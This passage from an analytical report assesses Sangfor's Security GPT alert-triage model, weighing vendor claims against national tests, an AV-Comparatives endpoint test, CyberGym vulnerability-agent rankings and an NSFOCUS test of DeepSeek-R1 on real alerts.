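Dismissing a real attack may be the hardest failure to notice, because nobody investigates an alert the system has closed. 数说安全 reports that Security GPT can reduce alert noise by up to 99 percent. Sangfor's product page cites a Forrester figure of 11,047 alerts a day for a security team, so a 99 percent reduction would leave about 110. If one in 1,000 of the discarded alerts belonged to a real attack, the system would hide about 11 of them a day. A team that checked 100 discarded alerts at random each day would need about ten days, on average, to find one. The risk may grow as the system learns which activity is normal for a business, since a patient attacker can imitate it. Sangfor has analysts verify what the system learns from past false alarms, which should help.

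The model might hallucinate part of its explanation, such as by describing a command that the attacker never ran or tracing the upload to the wrong account. Sangfor claims in the A3 paper that its experts' corrections have brought hallucinations below 0.1 percent. It doesn't specify whether this is a percentage of sentences, incidents or something else, which would mean very different error rates. Nearly 60 percent of the Chinese security vendors that 数说安全 surveyed named hallucination as an obstacle. The practical safeguard is to link every statement to the original record so that an analyst can check it before acting.

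If the web server runs an online shop, automatically disconnecting it stops sales, which may cost more than the attack would have. Quarantining one file is usually easier to undo, so it is a better action to automate first. Observation Mode lets customers compare the system's recommendations with their own decisions before handing over control. However, even 300 correct recommendations in a row would be statistically compatible with an error rate of about 1 percent. Sangfor does not say how long customers should observe the system before switching modes, or whether the system can automatically reverse a wrong action.

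## What outside tests and assessments show

Nobody outside Sangfor appears to have published a test of Security GPT's main claims, including those about its detection rate, its false alarms and the time it saves. Such tests may still exist, especially since the search for Chinese certificates and customer trials was short. The outside evidence found concerns Sangfor's other products or other companies' models.

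### China's national tests

China runs national tests of AI in cybersecurity, and some of the tasks are very close to Security GPT's. The 2026 results came out on 14 September at the opening of the country's cybersecurity week in Jinan (新华社, *2026年国家网络安全宣传周开幕*, 2026). Sangfor's rival Topsec (天融信) told investors that 151 organisations and 251 teams had taken part across eight scenarios (*2026年10月29日投资者关系活动记录表*, 2026). No list of placings has turned up for any year, so it is unknown whether Sangfor entered or how it did.

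The annex *测试场景说明* (2025) describes seven scenarios and probably belongs to the previous year's round, although it names neither the test nor the organiser. In one scenario, an AI agent receives emails, the commands that employees' computers ran, and records of domain-name lookups. It has to find phishing messages, odd commands and any data that an attacker is sending out through the lookups, then work out which belong to the same attack and propose a response. In another, the system triages alerts by reading them with the original request and the server's reply, and picks out the attacks that succeeded.

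The organisers score triage mainly on accuracy and on the share of real attacks missed. They need both measures because, if 99 of every 100 alerts were false, a system that dismissed everything would be 99 percent accurate but miss every attack. A published score for Security GPT on this task would be more informative than any figure Sangfor has released, provided the organisers also disclosed how many of the test alerts were real.

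### A laboratory test of Sangfor's endpoint product

The most detailed independent test of a Sangfor security product is AV-Comparatives' *EDR Detection Validation Certification Test 2026* (2026). In March 2026, this Austrian testing laboratory ran a 14-step attack against computers protected by version 20.0 of Sangfor Athena AI-Native EPP, software for laptops and servers. The laboratory does not mention Security GPT in its description of the product or state who paid for the test.

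The attack began with a phishing email that linked to a fake Adobe Reader update. Once an employee's account ran the file, the malware hid inside the Chrome browser, set itself to restart automatically and explored the network. The testers then requested data that an attacker can use to try to recover a service account's password. They moved to a file server and from there to the domain controller, which manages everyone's accounts, where they created a new administrator account and copied every user's password data. AV-Comparatives had switched off blocking so the attack could finish, and Sangfor did not know the steps in advance.

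The product raised alerts at 4 of the 14 steps. It recorded usable telemetry at every step except the final theft of password data, which also raised no alert. The first alert came at step seven, when the attacker reached the file server. A team that read only the alerts would have learned of the attack only after the phishing, the hidden malware and the attempt on the service account.

AV-Comparatives argues that a product can still be said to have detected an activity without raising an alert if an analyst can find that activity in the telemetry. That is fair for a large team with time to search, but less so for the understaffed teams to which Sangfor sells automation. Telemetry also varies widely in quality. At the exploration step, AV-Comparatives credited the product for recording one connection to the domain controller, but noted that the record did not show the commands the testers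 had run.

AV-Comparatives certified the product but called the overall result mixed and described early alerting and coverage of password theft as "noticeably less mature". Certification requires visibility at two-thirds of the steps, or 10 of 14. Telemetry counts as much as an alert, so a product that raised no alerts could probably pass if it recorded enough events and linked them together. The laboratory publishes reports only for products that pass, so readers cannot see how many failed.

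Sangfor did best at avoiding false alarms. The testers ran five harmless administrative tasks that might look suspicious, and the product handled all five without excessive or misleading alerts. But the sample is small, and a product that overreacted to 30 percent of such tasks would still pass all five about one time in six.

The test also gives some outside support for the claim that Sangfor's software joins alerts into incidents, since the software grouped 23 alerts into 2 incidents. At step 12, the testers moved their malware from a remote-management process into a Windows Update process, and the product's AI analysis view showed the move correctly. This is a rare outside check of an explanation from a Sangfor AI feature, but AV-Comparatives did not score those features, and its section on them summarizes what Sangfor supplied.

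A language model such as Security GPT could in principle have read the telemetry from the nine steps that were recorded without an alert and warned the team. The test was not designed to show whether it would have done so.

### Certificates and analyst listings

Security GPT's only known official registration is the "deep synthesis" filing, which does not measure how many attacks the model catches. Topsec (天融信) says its own security model completed the same filing in 2024, along with a separate one for generative AI services.

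The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, assesses what security agents can do. In October 2026 it released its first results for agents that look for software vulnerabilities. 人民邮电报's *中国信通院发布AI漏洞挖掘能力标尺，360图龙锋全国首个通过评估* (2026) reports that a system from the Chinese company 360 was the first to pass the assessment, which covered 12 requirements on matters such as automation and accuracy. A Topsec agent that protects the interfaces between programs has also passed a CAICT assessment. No CAICT assessment of Security GPT was found, and neither of these assessments would have tested alert triage.

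Research firms such as IDC and Gartner publish market studies that name vendors, who then advertise their inclusion. IDC's October 2026 roadmap for China covers 24 security technologies that use AI. NSFOCUS appears under 12 of them, more than any other security vendor, according to AI云科技汇's *绿盟科技入选 IDC 24 项 AI 赋能安全技术路线图，12 项技术入围，居安全厂商首位* (2026). A roadmap shows which technologies are maturing and who sells them, so a vendor can appear in many categories without anyone testing its products against attacks.

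IDC also published a 2026 technical assessment of appliances that run security language models, a category much closer to Security GPT. Topsec (天融信) says its own model was included but gives no score. It is not clear whether Sangfor is in that assessment or in the roadmap.

Market research and brokers' notes can also make one company figure look like several independent findings. Two brokers' notes repeat the 95.7 percent detection rate, but neither broker ran a test. 数说安全 compared vendors, which makes its report more useful than a broker's note, but it also relied on a briefing from Sangfor. No measurements published by customers could be found.

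### CyberGym and "Sangfor AI"

In August 2026, Sangfor gained publicity from CyberGym, an international benchmark for AI agents that work on software flaws. In each of its 1,507 tasks, the agent receives a short description of a known vulnerability in an open-source program, studies the source code and has to produce an input that triggers the flaw.

ITBear's *国产AI安全智能体Sangfor AI崭露头角 全球排名前四领跑国内*, a promotional-sounding article of 1 August, reports that an agent called Sangfor AI solved 1,301 CyberGym tasks, or 86.3 percent, placing it in the world's top four and ahead of OpenAI and Anthropic. The ranking had changed by 5 August, when a system with 90.8 percent was third, according to IT之家's *国际 AI 安全榜单 CyberGym 今日放榜* (2026). 中国科学报's *中国智能体位列国际AI安全基准榜前二* (2026) reported on 19 August that Sangfor AI had risen to first with 93.1 percent, solving about 100 more tasks than before.

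These placings come from the press and the entrants, not from CyberGym's own leaderboard. CGAIG's *Fudan Team Ranks Second Globally in Latest International AI Cybersecurity Benchmark* (2026), published by a centre at Fudan University, puts Fudan's agent second with 91.2 percent. This fits the newspaper's account and gives the August result some support from a competitor.

Sangfor lost its lead to 360, which had reached a 99.4 percent success rate on CyberGym by 30 October, according to *刷新世界纪录！360图龙锋以99.4%漏洞挖掘成功率登顶CyberGym* (2026), a company announcement that 财经网 republished. That leaves about nine tasks unsolved, so CyberGym can no longer distinguish between the best systems.

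For its 86.3 percent run, Sangfor AI used GLM-5.2, a general model that anyone can download, from the Chinese company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu). In its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released on 16 June 2026. CAISI rated its cyber abilities as similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February. None of the sources found for this report names the base model for Sangfor's later run.

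Other companies have tested their own agents with models from the same family, and the results give some idea of how much the software around a model contributes. Tencent (2026) reports that GLM-5.1 scored 68.7 percent when Zhipu ran it in Claude Code, a general coding agent, and 84.0 percent in Tencent's security system. Tencent's *Xuanwu Atuin AI on CyberGym* (2026) gives the result after an upgrade to GLM-5.2, and NSFOCUS has published scores for its own agent.

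| Agent system | Base model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, run by Zhipu | GLM-5.1 | 68.7% |
| Tencent Atuin AI | GLM-5.1 | 84.0% |
| Tencent Atuin AI | GLM-5.2 | 84.8% |
| Sangfor AI | GLM-5.2 | 86.3% |
| NSFOCUS AI | GLM-5.2 | 93.6% |
| NSFOCUS AI | GLM-5.3 | 95.0% |

Tencent gained less than one point by changing the model from GLM-5.1 to GLM-5.2 and 15 points by changing the surrounding system. Sangfor's engineering therefore probably accounts for much of its score. ITBear describes a group of agents that pursue separate theories about a flaw and share only evidence, including failed attempts, so that they don't repeat each other's mistakes. Before the system submits an answer, a reviewing step checks whether the crash is repeatable and whether the intended flaw caused it.

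Sangfor AI was probably not Security GPT. ITBear never uses that name and describes Sangfor AI as a tool for checking code during software development. GLM-5.2 also came out two months after 数说安全 described the models behind Security GPT, so it cannot have been among them, though Sangfor may have added it since.

Even if the two shared a model, CyberGym results would reveal little about how well Security GPT does its main job. Every CyberGym task contains a real flaw for the agent to trigger, whereas most alerts a SOC analyst sees have no attack behind them, and the analyst has to recognise that. CyberGym has no harmless cases, so it doesn't measure false alarms, and it has no phishing messages.

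### How a general model handled real alerts

The NSFOCUS test of DeepSeek-R1 is much closer to the work of a SOC. In February 2025, NSFOCUS gave the model alerts that sensors on real networks had raised and experts had labelled, in three rounds of 75 real attacks and 25 false alarms each. Across the three rounds, the model caught every attack but wrongly flagged 41 of the 75 false alarms as attacks.

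NSFOCUS emphasises the model's false-positive rate of 54.67 percent and calls it unacceptable in practice. The model's overall accuracy was 86.33 percent, and only about 15 percent of its alerts were wrong. NSFOCUS sells a rival model, NSFGPT, so it had a reason to choose the least flattering figure. But the false-positive rate was also the most useful of the three here, because the other two depend on the proportion of real alerts in the sample, which was three-quarters.

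If instead 10 of 1,000 alerts were real, DeepSeek-R1 would, at the same error rates, keep all 10 but also about 541 of the 990 false alarms. The team's queue would shrink by 45 percent, well short of the "up to 99 percent" reduction reported for Security GPT, and about 98 percent of the remaining alerts would still be false. The estimate is rough because the test was small and the results varied. The model's accuracy ranged from 82 to 90 percent between rounds. It missed no attacks, so it misjudged between 10 and 18 of the 25 false alarms in each round.

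NSFGPT scored 98.33 percent on the same task, or 5 errors in 300. NSFOCUS doesn't break the errors down, but it concedes that DeepSeek-R1 caught more of the attacks, so at least one of the five was a missed attack. It also reports that tuning can bring NSFGPT's false-positive rate below 1 percent, depending on the environment. The test included only 75 false alarms, so a single mistake on them would put the rate above 1 percent. Either NSFGPT made no such mistake here and all five errors were missed attacks, or the lower rate comes from somewhere else. The comparison suggests that a specialised model can avoid many of a general model's false alarms, which is what Sangfor claims for its own. But NSFOCUS was testing its own product, and both models are now old.

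Both models were worse at deciding whether an attack had succeeded, which usually matters more to the team than whether someone attempted one. DeepSeek-R1 was right 76.33 percent of the time and NSFGPT 91.67 percent.

Newer general models may do better. *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* (eWeek, 2026) reports that two outside companies, Semgrep and Graphistry, tested GLM-5.2 and found it competitive on some vulnerability and investigation tasks. If free models keep catching up with vendors' models, a vendor's advantage will depend more on its data and tools than on its tuning.

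DeepSeek-R1 was also slow. It took 32 seconds per alert, and about two-thirds of its output was intermediate reasoning. NSFGPT took less than a tenth of the time. Sangfor's product page cites 11,047 alerts a day for a security team, which one copy of DeepSeek-R1, handling alerts one at a time, would need about 98 hours to process. NSFOCUS recommends letting small models and conventional rules handle most alerts first, much as Sangfor reportedly does with its own small models.
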